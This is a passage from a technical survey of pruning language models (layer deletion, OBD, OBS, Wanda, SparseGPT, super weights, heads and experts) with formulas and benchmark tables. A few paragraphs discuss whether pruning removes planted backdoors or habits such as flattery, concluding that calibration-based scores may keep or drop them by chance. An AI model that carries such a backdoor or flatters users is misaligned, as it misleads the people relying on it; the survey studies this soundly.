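The original model kept most of its MMLU score at half depth, although its perplexity was so high that it could hardly produce text. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice tests are easier because the model has to pick one token out of two or four, while an open-ended answer needs many correct tokens chosen from thousands. LayerSkip brought the perplexity back down but recovered only a fifth of the TriviaQA score.

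Newer models may depend more on their full depth. The original Llama 3 8B had a Wikipedia perplexity of about 110,000 when stopped halfway through its layers, and it scored 27.6% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Elhoushi and colleagues link this to Llama 3's longer pre-training. Adding LayerSkip also reduced its full-depth performance more, with MMLU falling from 66.5% to 60.5%.

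LayerSkip is mainly used to speed up generation while keeping the later layers. The early layers draft several tokens, and the remaining layers check them together and correct the first mistake. This made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast. Since the full model checks every token, its unwanted behaviors should remain along with its abilities. Stopping early without the check means using a different, shallower model, which would need its own tests.

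### Deleting layers that change little

Researchers have also deleted layers from language models that had no such preparation. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by how far it turns the residual stream, a measure they call Block Influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i \cdot x_{i+1}}{\lVert x_i \rVert\,\lVert x_{i+1} \rVert}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average is over all tokens in the calibration data, here text from books. ShortGPT then deletes the layers with the lowest scores.

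Gromov and colleagues score a block of $n$ consecutive layers, using the angle between what enters the block at layer $\ell$ and what leaves it:

$$d(x_\ell, x_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_\ell \cdot x_{\ell+n}}{\lVert x_\ell \rVert\,\lVert x_{\ell+n} \rVert}\right)$$

They compute this distance at the last token of each text and average it over many texts. They then delete the block with the smallest average distance and join the layers on either side of it. An optional round of light fine-tuning, which they call healing, helps the later layers adjust to their new input.

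Both scores ignore the length of the vectors, a weakness that *FinerCut* (2024) points out for angular distance. A layer that doubled every number in the residual stream would score zero.

The scores also tend to fall with depth for a reason that has little to do with usefulness. Most current models are "pre-norm", meaning each layer rescales its input to a standard size before processing it. Men and colleagues show that at the start of training, the length of the residual stream in such a model grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, while the size of each layer's addition stays about constant. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. A layer that acts on a stream of length 2 then has a BI of $1 - \sqrt{4/5} \approx 0.11$, while a later layer that acts on a stream of length 8 has a BI of $1 - \sqrt{64/65} \approx 0.008$.

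The proof covers only untrained networks, though Men and colleagues saw the same similarity between input and output in trained ones. They also found that removing layers with higher scores generally did more damage. The last layer is an exception to the trend with depth. Deleting it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, almost entirely because of the loss of its MLP.

Other measurements agree that later layers do less. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, layers in the second half contribute much less to the residual stream than those in the first half, and that skipping them has a much smaller effect on later computation and on the output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It reports that some attention heads, concentrated in the deeper layers, direct much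 of their attention to the marker at the start of the text, and that removing these heads barely changes accuracy.

### How much can go

Gromov and colleagues deleted larger and larger blocks of layers from seven models with between 2.7 and 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came once they had removed about 45–55% of the layers from Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models of 2023. Healing, a small amount of fine-tuning after the layers are removed, delayed the drop slightly.

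Deleting the deepest layers except the last is a simpler rule that worked almost as well with healing, but did badly without it even when only a small fraction of the layers was removed. The healing used at most 328 million tokens of ordinary web text, so Gromov and colleagues conclude that it repairs the join where layers were removed rather than teaching the model new facts.

Removing layers did damage even where MMLU scores stayed flat. In the healed models, the loss on predicting ordinary text rose steadily with each layer removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed. Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a passage) began to fall as soon as any layers were removed.

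ShortGPT's results for Llama-2-7B show a wider gap. Deleting nine of the 32 layers lowered the MMLU score only from 45.39% to 43.96%, but the score for summarising news articles fell from 19.40 to 0.67. Replacing the deleted layers with small MLPs and training again raised the summarisation score only to 4.89. The 13-billion-parameter model's summarisation score fell less, from 23.45 to 17.59, when a quarter of its layers were deleted. In a compressed version of the 7B model, deleting nine layers raised perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78 but also slightly raised the MMLU score, so a test on MMLU alone would not have shown the damage.

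### The cost to long reasoning

Reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, lose ability when far fewer layers are removed. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B using ShortGPT's score. Accuracy declined slowly on MMLU, but on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, it dropped sharply after the loss of a single layer and was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone.

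They then varied how many tokens the models could use for thinking, from 512 to 8,192. An intact reasoning model does better with a higher limit. Qwen3-8B still improved with more thinking after losing one layer, but after losing two or three its accuracy dropped and extra thinking hardly helped. A second model, s1.1-7B, was more fragile, and after it lost two layers its accuracy stayed flat or fell as the limit rose. The pattern was similar when they removed the deepest layers or merged neighbouring ones instead of using ShortGPT's score.

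The damaged models often repeated themselves. On one AIME24 problem, s1.1-7B with one layer missing correctly found that the prime it needed was 17, but then kept repeating the same statement about divisibility by 17 and failed to reach the correct answer. Fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the gap to the original model still widened as the thinking budget grew. Wang, Lyu and colleagues leave open whether retraining on a much larger scale would repair the damage.

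A pruned model's lower score could mean that it can no longer solve a problem, or that it now solves it only rarely. To distinguish these cases, Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, sampled up to 2,048 answers to each mathematics problem and 512 to each coding problem, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. They pruned two recent models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash, without retraining them. The table shows how many problems each pruned model solved, as a percentage of the number the original model solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

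| Half removed of the | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.6 | 100.4 |
| Width of the MLPs | 48.4 | 18.8 |
| Layers | 9.4 | 5.4 |

After layer deletion, most of the lost problems stayed unsolved even with hundreds or thousands of attempts. The comparison with expert removal is not quite even, because removing half the layers also removes attention heads, while removing experts leaves the computation per token almost unchanged. At lower deletion rates, some versions of the Qwen model solved more problems than the original on Minerva, a set of 272 mathematics problems, but fewer on the 2026 AIME.

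Researchers disagree about why reasoning is so sensitive. One possibility is that small errors accumulate. If every token had a 0.1% chance of containing an error that ruins the answer, a one-token answer would avoid such an error 99.9% of the time, but a 5,000-token solution would avoid one less than 1% of the time. Men and colleagues suspect something like this happens in summarisation.

Gromov and colleagues tested the idea by having pruned versions of Llama-2-70B write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of deletions, which suggests that length alone is not the problem and that the deeper layers matter for reasoning itself. The test is fairly weak because the intact model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with about 69% when it answered directly, and the final answer was still one of four options.

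*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* complicates the second explanation. It found no evidence that models use additional depth to combine intermediate results on questions that require chaining several facts. It describes the deeper layers as making finer adjustments to the residual stream. Such adjustments could matter little for a multiple-choice answer but a great deal over thousands of tokens. That would fit both sets of results, but neither experiment tests it directly.

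### What layer removal selects for

LayerDrop's every-other rule selects layers for removal by position alone, whereas the similarity scores select layers that barely change the residual stream's direction, on average, over the calibration text. That average gives little weight to rare inputs. If a layer left the residual stream unchanged at 999 tokens in a thousand and rotated it by a right angle at the remaining one, its BI would be 0.001, and it would be among the first layers removed. The score would be the same whether the layer's rare function was a planted backdoor or a skill that the calibration text seldom requires.

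Unwanted behaviour that depends on the early layers, or that appears throughout ordinary text, would probably remain after layer removal. The dormant neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT were also concentrated in the first half of the network, where pruning by similarity score rarely removes layers.

Gromov and colleagues note that one can compute the distances on data from a particular task instead of general text. This would protect the task, because layers active on it would have larger distances and be kept. Removing a behaviour would instead require removing a layer that is active on that behaviour and idle on everything else. Such a layer may not exist, since each layer contains many heads and thousands of neurons with different functions.

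The layer-removal studies discussed here tested models on exam questions, translation, summarisation, mathematics and code. None measured a particular unwanted behaviour before and after deleting layers, so they do not show that removing layers can eliminate such a behaviour while leaving the rest of the model intact.

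## Weight pruning: how a score decides what goes

Weight pruning removes single weights instead of whole layers. Ablating each weight separately would take 7 billion runs for a language model with 7 billion weights, so pruning methods estimate how much removing each weight would raise the loss, using quantities that take less computation.

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla used the now familiar loop of scoring the trained weights, setting the lowest-scoring ones to zero, retraining the rest and repeating. Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so several methods for these models are "one-shot", meaning they score and delete weights once, without retraining.

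### Scores from a Taylor expansion

A Taylor expansion estimates how a function changes near a point from its slope and curvature there. If training has reached weights $w$ and something changes each weight $w_k$ by a small amount $\delta_k$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_k g_k\,\delta_k + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k H_{kk}\,\delta_k^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq k} H_{jk}\,\delta_j\,\delta_k$$

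Here $g_k$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to weight $k$. $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Its diagonal entry $H_{kk}$ is the curvature along weight $k$, and $H_{jk}$ measures how much the effect of changing one weight depends on the other. Deleting weight $k$ alone means setting $\delta_k = -w_k$ and leaving every other weight unchanged, which gives

$$\Delta L_k \approx -g_k w_k + \frac{1}{2} H_{kk} w_k^2$$

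The main scores keep different parts of this formula.

The **first-order** score drops the curvature term and keeps only weight times gradient, $|g_k w_k|$. SNIP, a method from 2018, uses this score to prune a network before training, when the gradients are still large. At the end of training, the average gradient is close to zero, so the score carries little information. It can also mislead when the curvature is large. For a weight of 0.5 with gradient 0.2 and curvature 2, the first-order term predicts that deletion will lower the loss by 0.1. The curvature term adds 0.25, so the full estimate is a rise of 0.15, even though reducing the weight slightly would lower the loss.

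Taking the absolute value of the score also discards its sign, which indicates whether deleting the weight should raise or lower the loss. Some methods for removing a specific behaviour keep the sign.

**Optimal Brain Damage (OBD).** Le Cun, Denker and Solla assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and ignored the interactions between weights. The score is then

$$s_k = \frac{1}{2} H_{kk} w_k^2$$

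At a minimum of the training loss, the curvature cannot be negative, so no weight gets a score below zero. By this estimate, deleting a weight either raises the training loss or leaves it unchanged. The score therefore cannot identify weights that reduce accuracy on new examples, although deleting low-scoring weights may remove some of them.

**Magnitude.** If the curvature is also the same for every weight, ranking by $\frac{1}{2} H_{kk} w_k^2$ gives the same order as ranking by $|w_k|$. Magnitude pruning needs no data and almost no computation.

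Le Cun and colleagues compared OBD with magnitude pruning on a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting weights by OBD score raised the loss much less than deleting them by magnitude, and deleting them at random raised it too much to plot on the same graph. With retraining, performance on training and test data stayed almost the same until they had deleted about 1,500 weights, or 60%.

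"Optimal Brain Damage" (OBD) also compared the sum of the deleted weights' scores with the actual rise in loss. The two matched up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the network. Beyond that, the loss rose faster than predicted, partly because the interactions that OBD ignores became more important.

In a larger version of the network, the scores suggested removing the whole second-to-last layer. Removing it increased the squared error tenfold on the training set and by half on the test set, but slightly reduced the number of test digits the network misclassified. So even a good estimate of the loss may not predict how pruning affects the behaviour people care about.

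### Adjusting the weights that remain

In 1992, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), which keeps the interactions. Instead of deleting a weight and leaving the rest alone, it looks for the change to all the weights that removes weight $q$ at the least cost. In symbols, it minimises $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$ subject to $\delta_q = -w_q$. The solution gives both a score and an adjustment for the other weights:

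$$s_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}} \qquad\qquad \delta = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1} e_q$$

The vector $e_q$ has a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere, so $H^{-1} e_q$ is column $q$ of the inverse Hessian. If $H$ is diagonal, the score reduces to OBD's and the other weights do not change.

An example with two identical units shows why the adjustment matters. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of three units, and we want to delete two of the three weights. Units A and B carry the same signal, each with weight 0.5, and unit C carries an unrelated signal with weight 0.7. The output is exactly right, the loss is half the squared error, and each unit's activations have a norm of 1, so every $H_{kk}$ is 1.

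| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Deletes | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | A and B | 0.5 |
| OBD | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.245 | A and B | 0.5 |
| OBS, first deletion | about 0 | about 0 | 0.245 | A | about 0 |
| OBS, second deletion | – | 0.5 | 0.245 | C | 0.245 |

Magnitude and OBD both delete A and B, which removes their shared signal altogether. OBD predicts a rise of 0.25, the sum of the two scores, but the true rise is 0.5. Each score is right for a single deletion and wrong for the pair, because each assumes that the other copy is still there. OBS deletes A and raises B's weight from 0.5 to 1, so the output does not change. It then computes new scores. B now does all the work and scores 0.5, so C goes instead. (With exact copies, $H$ has no inverse, so the method adds a small constant to the diagonal first. This is why the scores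 are "about" zero.)

The same thing happens if the signal shared by A and B drives an unwanted behavior that lowers the loss. OBS would preserve that behavior by moving it into B. Adjusting the remaining weights preserves whatever lowers the loss more reliably than deletion alone.

Hassibi and Stork tested magnitude pruning, OBD and OBS on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each method deleted a different weight. After magnitude pruning or OBD, the network could not relearn XOR even with retraining, but after OBS it made no errors. In repeated runs from different starting weights, only OBS deleted the right weight every time. On three small classification benchmarks, OBS reduced one network from 58 weights to 14, another from 39 to 15 and a third from 39 to 4, without changing their accuracy on training or test data.

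These networks were tiny. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so it has nearly 7 million entries for a network with 2,600 weights and about $5 \times 10^{19}$ for a model with 7 billion.

### Scores for language models

Pruning methods for large language models avoid the full Hessian by working on one layer at a time. They are designed to preserve each layer's output on calibration data, without computing the whole model's loss.

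Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed Wanda, short for "pruning by weights and activations". For the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to output $i$, the score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the norm of input $j$, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the calibration tokens. The reason for multiplying is simple. Deleting the weight changes the layer's output at each token by $W_{ij}$ times the input at that token, so the squared changes add up to $W_{ij}^2 \lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$, which is the square of the score.

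Wanda and magnitude pruning can disagree completely. Take two weights that lead into the same output:

| Weight | Input norm | Magnitude score | Wanda score | Squared change in output if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.1 weight, while Wanda deletes the 0.5 weight, which changes the output 16 times less than deleting the 0.1 weight would. Such cases are common in practice. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models above roughly 6 billion parameters develop a few features about 100 times larger than the others, and that zeroing these features makes predictions much worse. A small weight applied to one of these features can therefore matter a great deal.

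Sun and colleagues point out that Wanda amounts to applying OBD to each output of each layer. Wanda's score also appears, squared, in dropout's penalty for linear regression, which is proportional to the sum of $w_j^2 \lVert x_j \rVert^2$. In that setting, dropout most heavily penalizes the weights that Wanda would delete last.

Wanda's score doesn't account for what happens after the layer. A weight may change its own layer's output a lot without affecting the model's predictions, if later layers don't use the change. Gradients provide some information about these later effects. *Wanda++* (2025) credits a 2023 paper by Das and colleagues with showing that first-order gradients still improve on Wanda's score, and proposes adding gradients computed over one region of the model at a time.

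Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, brought the OBS adjustment to language models. For each layer they look for a mask $M$ and new weights $\widehat{W}$ that minimise

$$\left\lVert W X - (M \odot \widehat{W})\,X \right\rVert_2^2$$

where $X$ holds the layer's inputs on the calibration data. This error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the OBS formulas are exact for a single deletion, and the Hessian (up to a constant factor) is just $X X^{\top}$, which depends only on the inputs. Every output of the layer starts with the same Hessian. The difficulty is that each output loses different weights, and would then need a matrix inverse of its own. SparseGPT goes through the inputs in a fixed order and, after deleting a weight, adjusts only the weights on inputs it has not yet reached. All outputs can then share one sequence of inverses. The adjustment is less complete than in full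 OBS, but Frantar and Alistarh could prune models of 175 billion parameters in under four and a half hours.

The result also depends on which weights are ranked together. Magnitude pruning can delete the smallest half of the weights in each layer, or the smallest half of those leading into each output. Unpruned LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 5.68. Sun and colleagues got 17.29 when they pruned it with the layer-wide ranking, 13.41 with the ranking per output, and 8.86 when they ranked the weights leaving each input. Weights that leave the same input have the same input norm, so magnitude and Wanda rank them identically. Nearly three quarters of the extra perplexity from the layer-wide ranking therefore disappeared once magnitude pruning stopped comparing weights whose inputs were on different scales.

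### How much can go

Magnitude pruning became popular through work on image classifiers. Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) removed about 89% of the weights in AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, going from 61 million to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. They retrained the network between rounds of deletion.

Large language models tolerate much less pruning without retraining. Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning preserved OPT-175B's accuracy only up to 10% sparsity, and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30%. SparseGPT reached 60% with little increase in perplexity. The table gives Sun and colleagues' results at 50% sparsity, also without retraining. Accuracy is the mean over seven tests that the models answered without worked examples.

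| Method | LLaMA-7B perplexity | LLaMA-7B accuracy | LLaMA-65B perplexity | LLaMA-65B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.68 | 59.99% | 3.56 | 66.97% |
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 46.94% | 5.90 | 62.74% |
| SparseGPT | 7.22 | 54.94% | 4.57 | 66.30% |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 54.21% | 4.57 | 66.67% |

Larger models lose less at the same sparsity, as Frantar and Alistarh also found in the OPT and BLOOM families. The 65-billion-parameter model kept almost all its average accuracy over seven tests, but its perplexity rose by 28%, and an average can hide larger losses on individual tests.

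Wanda matches SparseGPT at this level even though it never adjusts the surviving weights. Adding an adjustment step to Wanda made no difference on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, but at 70% it reduced perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, still more than five times the original model's. This fits the early results on OBD, where adding up separate scores worked for light pruning but failed as pruning removed more weights.

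Retraining recovers much of the accuracy lost to pruning. Sun and colleagues fully fine-tuned the half-pruned LLaMA-7B on web text, keeping its mask fixed and limiting training to three days on four GPUs. Its accuracy rose from 54.21% to 58.15%.

The ranking of the methods has mostly held up. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a paper on compressing a Polish language model, still describes Wanda as competitive with SparseGPT and much better than magnitude pruning. Results vary between models, though. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that Wanda and SparseGPT kept perplexity close to the original for most of the models it tested, but Wanda raised Falcon 7B's perplexity from 19.93 to 85.68.

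Scattered zeros do not make a model much faster on ordinary hardware, which still stores and multiplies them. Some NVIDIA chips can skip zeros in a regular pattern, such as two in every group of four weights. With this pattern, Sun and colleagues made LLaMA-7B 1.24 times as fast, but its perplexity rose to 11.53. Perplexity was 7.26 when Wanda could remove any half of the weights leading into each output.

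### The lottery ticket hypothesis

In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed an explanation for why a network might need all its weights during training yet work nearly as well with most of them removed afterwards. Under their lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network with random starting weights already contains a small subnetwork that can be trained alone to the same test accuracy, in no more training steps than the whole network needs.

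Their procedure for finding such a subnetwork uses magnitude pruning:

1. Save the network's random starting weights.
2. Train the whole network.
3. Delete the weights that ended up smallest, which gives a mask.
4. Reset the surviving weights to the values they had at the start.
5. Train the survivors alone, with the mask in place.

If the result matches the original network's accuracy, the subnetwork is a "winning ticket". The name refers to the number of subnetworks. A network with $n$ weights has $2^n$ of them, so a large network is likely to contain some trainable ones even if a random one has only a tiny chance of being trainable. The subnetwork trained much worse when the researchers gave the surviving weights new random values in step 4, so the starting values matter as well as the connections.

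A winning ticket shows that the deleted weights were not needed for the network's accuracy, given the right mask. They were still useful for finding the mask, which comes from training the whole network. The result doesn't show whether they did any harm, as they may have just been redundant or idle.

The procedure for finding a winning ticket gives little reason to expect the ticket to behave better than the full network. Step 5 uses the same data and the same loss, so a habit that lowered the loss the first time would probably come back, even though resetting the weights erases everything the network had learned.

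For large pre-trained models, the full procedure takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Jaiswal and colleagues in which one-shot magnitude pruning did as well as lottery ticket methods until 30–50% of the weights had been removed. Beyond that point, called "essential sparsity", performance collapsed. Magnitude pruning achieved less than this on OPT-175B, so the threshold evidently depends on the model and the test.

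### Super weights

In a few cases a single weight matters more than thousands of others. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found one such weight among the roughly 7 billion in Llama-7B. It is in an early layer, in the matrix that writes the MLP's output to the residual stream. The table compares the effect of deleting this super weight with the effect of deleting the 7,000 other largest weights, some of which are larger.

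| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |

The super weight multiplies an input that is already unusually large, which produces an enormous activation in one position of the residual stream. Residual connections carry this activation through all the later layers at the same size, whatever the prompt. Among other effects, it lowers the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the large activation, mean accuracy recovered to about 50%, so losing the activation explains only part of the damage.

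Magnitude does not distinguish a super weight from 7,000 other large weights that hardly matter. This is less of a problem for magnitude pruning in practice, since a rule that deletes the smallest half of the weights would keep a weight this large. Wanda's product should be a better measure of a super weight's importance, because both the weight and its input are large. Yu and colleagues locate super weights in a similar way, by running a single prompt and looking for spikes in both the inputs and the outputs of the matrix. They found at most six per model.

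Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletions in ten models. In the five for which they used Yu and colleagues' published positions, perplexity rose sharply every time. In OLMo-1B, for example, deleting two weights raised it from 13 to about 48,000. In the other five, they deleted the two largest weights in the same kind of matrix, and almost nothing changed. They conclude that the effect does not apply to all language models. But they did not search these last five models for activation spikes, so their test supports only the narrower conclusion that super weights cannot be identified by size alone.

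Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether such weights are good ones to train. When they trained only 4,096 super weight positions in OLMo-1B on a multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell from 60.65% to 26.30%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64.18%, although they ran that comparison only once. A score for how much a network depends on a weight therefore does not necessarily identify which weights are useful to change.

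### When gradients and ablation disagree

In *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, Ye (2026) compared a gradient-based score with ablation. The models were four-layer transformers trained either to reverse or to sort short lists of numbers. Each had 20 components to score: 16 attention heads (four per layer) and four MLPs. The models were trained on lists of three to seven numbers and tested on lists of eight to eleven, so they had to generalise to longer lists.

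For each component, Ye measured the size of the gradient with respect to its weights and how much accuracy fell when its output was fixed at its average value. Ye then compared how the two measures ranked the components, using a Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Over ten training runs per task, the correlation averaged 0.73 for reversing and 0.32 for sorting. In one sorting run it was −0.11.

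In that run, Ye removed two components that had small gradients but a large effect under ablation, and accuracy on the longer lists fell from 65% to 33%. Removing two components with large gradients but a small effect under ablation raised accuracy to 68.5%. A rule that deleted the components with the smallest gradients could therefore have badly damaged the model's ability to generalise while keeping parts it did not need.

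The 32-point fall is less informative than the correlations. Ye chose the two components partly because ablation had already shown that they mattered, so removing them was bound to hurt, and the paper gives the figures for only one sorting run. On lists of the trained lengths, removing high-gradient components lowered accuracy by more than 6 points in only one of nine sorting runs, from 91% to 52%, although Ye describes the effect as "a coin flip" between harmless and catastrophic.

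Ye attributes the gap to gradients tracking the training loss rather than generalisation. But the experiment also computed gradients on the longer lists, so a difference in data cannot be the whole explanation. Another reason may be that the size of a gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes, while ablation removes the component's contribution altogether. The first-order Taylor score multiplies the gradient by the weight for this reason. Ye did not test that score, OBD or Wanda, and did not test individual weights. The models were very small and the tasks artificial, and Ye leaves open whether the gap appears in larger models.

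### Loss on the calibration data

All these scores estimate how much removing a weight would change some loss or layer output on particular data. Scoring by magnitude requires no calibration data, but the weights' sizes still depend on the training loss. None of the formulas accounts for whether people want the function that a weight supports.

A weight's Wanda score depends on which tokens are in the calibration text. Suppose the text has 10,000 tokens. One weight of 0.1 has an input that is always 1, so its input norm is $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ and its score is 10. Another weight of 0.5 has an input that is 20 at a single token and zero at all the others, so its input norm is 20 and its score is also 10. If the calibration text did not include that token, the second weight would score zero and be among the first pruned, whether it contributed to a rare skill or a rare fault.

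A score based on the loss can protect a common fault. If a model flatters its users and the calibration text contains flattery, the weights that produce flattery help predict that text, so they score higher. Leaving flattery out of the text would lower the scores only of weights that don't help predict the rest of it.

A pruning score can mark the weights behind flattery for deletion only if flattery counts as an error in the data, for instance because each prompt is paired with a frank answer. For a weight that pushes the model towards flattery, the first-order term $-g_k w_k$ would then tend to be negative, meaning that deleting the weight should lower the loss. The usual score, $|g_k w_k|$, ignores the sign, so the weight would still rank as important and be kept.

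## Pruning attention heads, neurons and experts, and how networks compensate

Structured pruning removes whole units of computation, such as neurons, attention heads or experts, instead of scattered weights. Its coarsest form removes whole layers. Removing half the neurons in an MLP halves the size of its weight matrices, which ordinary hardware can then multiply faster. The speedup depends on how heavily loaded the hardware is. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed half of BERT's attention heads. The smaller model processed 17.5% more examples per second in batches of 16 or 64, but only 1.9% more when processing one at a time.

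The drawback is that removing a unit removes everything it does. Weight pruning can keep the few connections through which a neuron does something useful and delete the others, but neuron pruning has to keep or delete them all. The damage also depends on the kind of unit. In Song and Zheng's tests, removing experts did far less harm than narrowing the MLPs.

### Attention heads

Two studies from 2019 found that translation models had more attention heads than they needed. Michel and colleagues took an English-French model with 16 heads in each attention layer and removed the encoder's 96 self-attention heads one at a time, without retraining. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those improved it. From a starting score of 36.05, the changes ranged from a fall of 0.53 to a rise of 0.24.

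To remove many heads at once, they multiplied each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, normally 1, and measured how sensitive the loss was to it:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

This is the first-order score from weight pruning, applied to a head's whole output. Taking the absolute value before averaging stops examples where the head helps from cancelling examples where it hurts.

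Michel and colleagues deleted heads in order of this score and could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped sharply. In the translation model, 88 of the 96 encoder heads had no significant effect when removed alone, but far fewer could be removed together. This comparison is loose, because the 20% covers every kind of attention in the model, not only the encoder's. The heads that connect the translation to the source sentence mattered most. Reducing the last layer of these to its single best head lowered BLEU by 13.56.

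Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went further by letting the model adapt while it lost heads. They multiplied each head by a gate $g_i$ that switched on and off at random during training, with a separate learned probability for each head. The loss included a charge for every head likely to stay on:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

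A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate was either always open or always closed, so the heads with closed gates could be removed. On English-Russian news text, an encoder that kept 10 of its 48 heads lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, an encoder with four heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

The surviving heads had recognisable functions. Some attended to the next or previous word, some linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. With 17 heads left, the encoder still had heads for all of these functions. With fewer, Voita and colleagues found that heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too. They had frozen the decoder during this training so that it could not take over the encoder's functions.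 Because functions can move between heads, a list of deleted heads does not show which functions the model has lost.

Starting with many heads still helped. A model pruned from 144 heads to 36 across all kinds of attention scored 29.06 BLEU, compared with 28.56 for a model trained from scratch with 36 heads and 29.6 for the full model. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports a matching pattern in a simplified mathematical model of attention. With $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features in the data, roughly $H - F$ heads could be removed with little loss, leaving about one per feature.

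### Experts

A mixture-of-experts layer outputs the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by a gate value from the router. After an expert is pruned, each token that would have gone to it goes to the router's next choice instead, so pruning changes the layer's output only for those tokens.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by how much it contributes when the router does choose it:

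$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of calibration tokens that go to expert $j$, $g_j(x)$ is the gate value and $f_j(x)$ is the expert's output. Suppose one expert handles 1,000 tokens and contributes 1 per token, while another handles 10 tokens and contributes 5 per token. A rule that counts tokens would delete the second expert, and so would a rule that adds up contributions (1,000 against 50). REAP deletes the first, because it compares the averages, 1 and 5. It therefore protects rarely used specialists, whatever they specialise in, provided that the calibration data contains some of their tokens. If it contains none, $X_j$ is empty and the formula gives no score.

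Lasby and colleagues removed a quarter or half of the experts in every layer, without retraining. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Coding, original | 25% removed | 50% removed | Multiple choice, original | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.8 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 72.1 | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0 | 58.5 | 51.5 | 74.7 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
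| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

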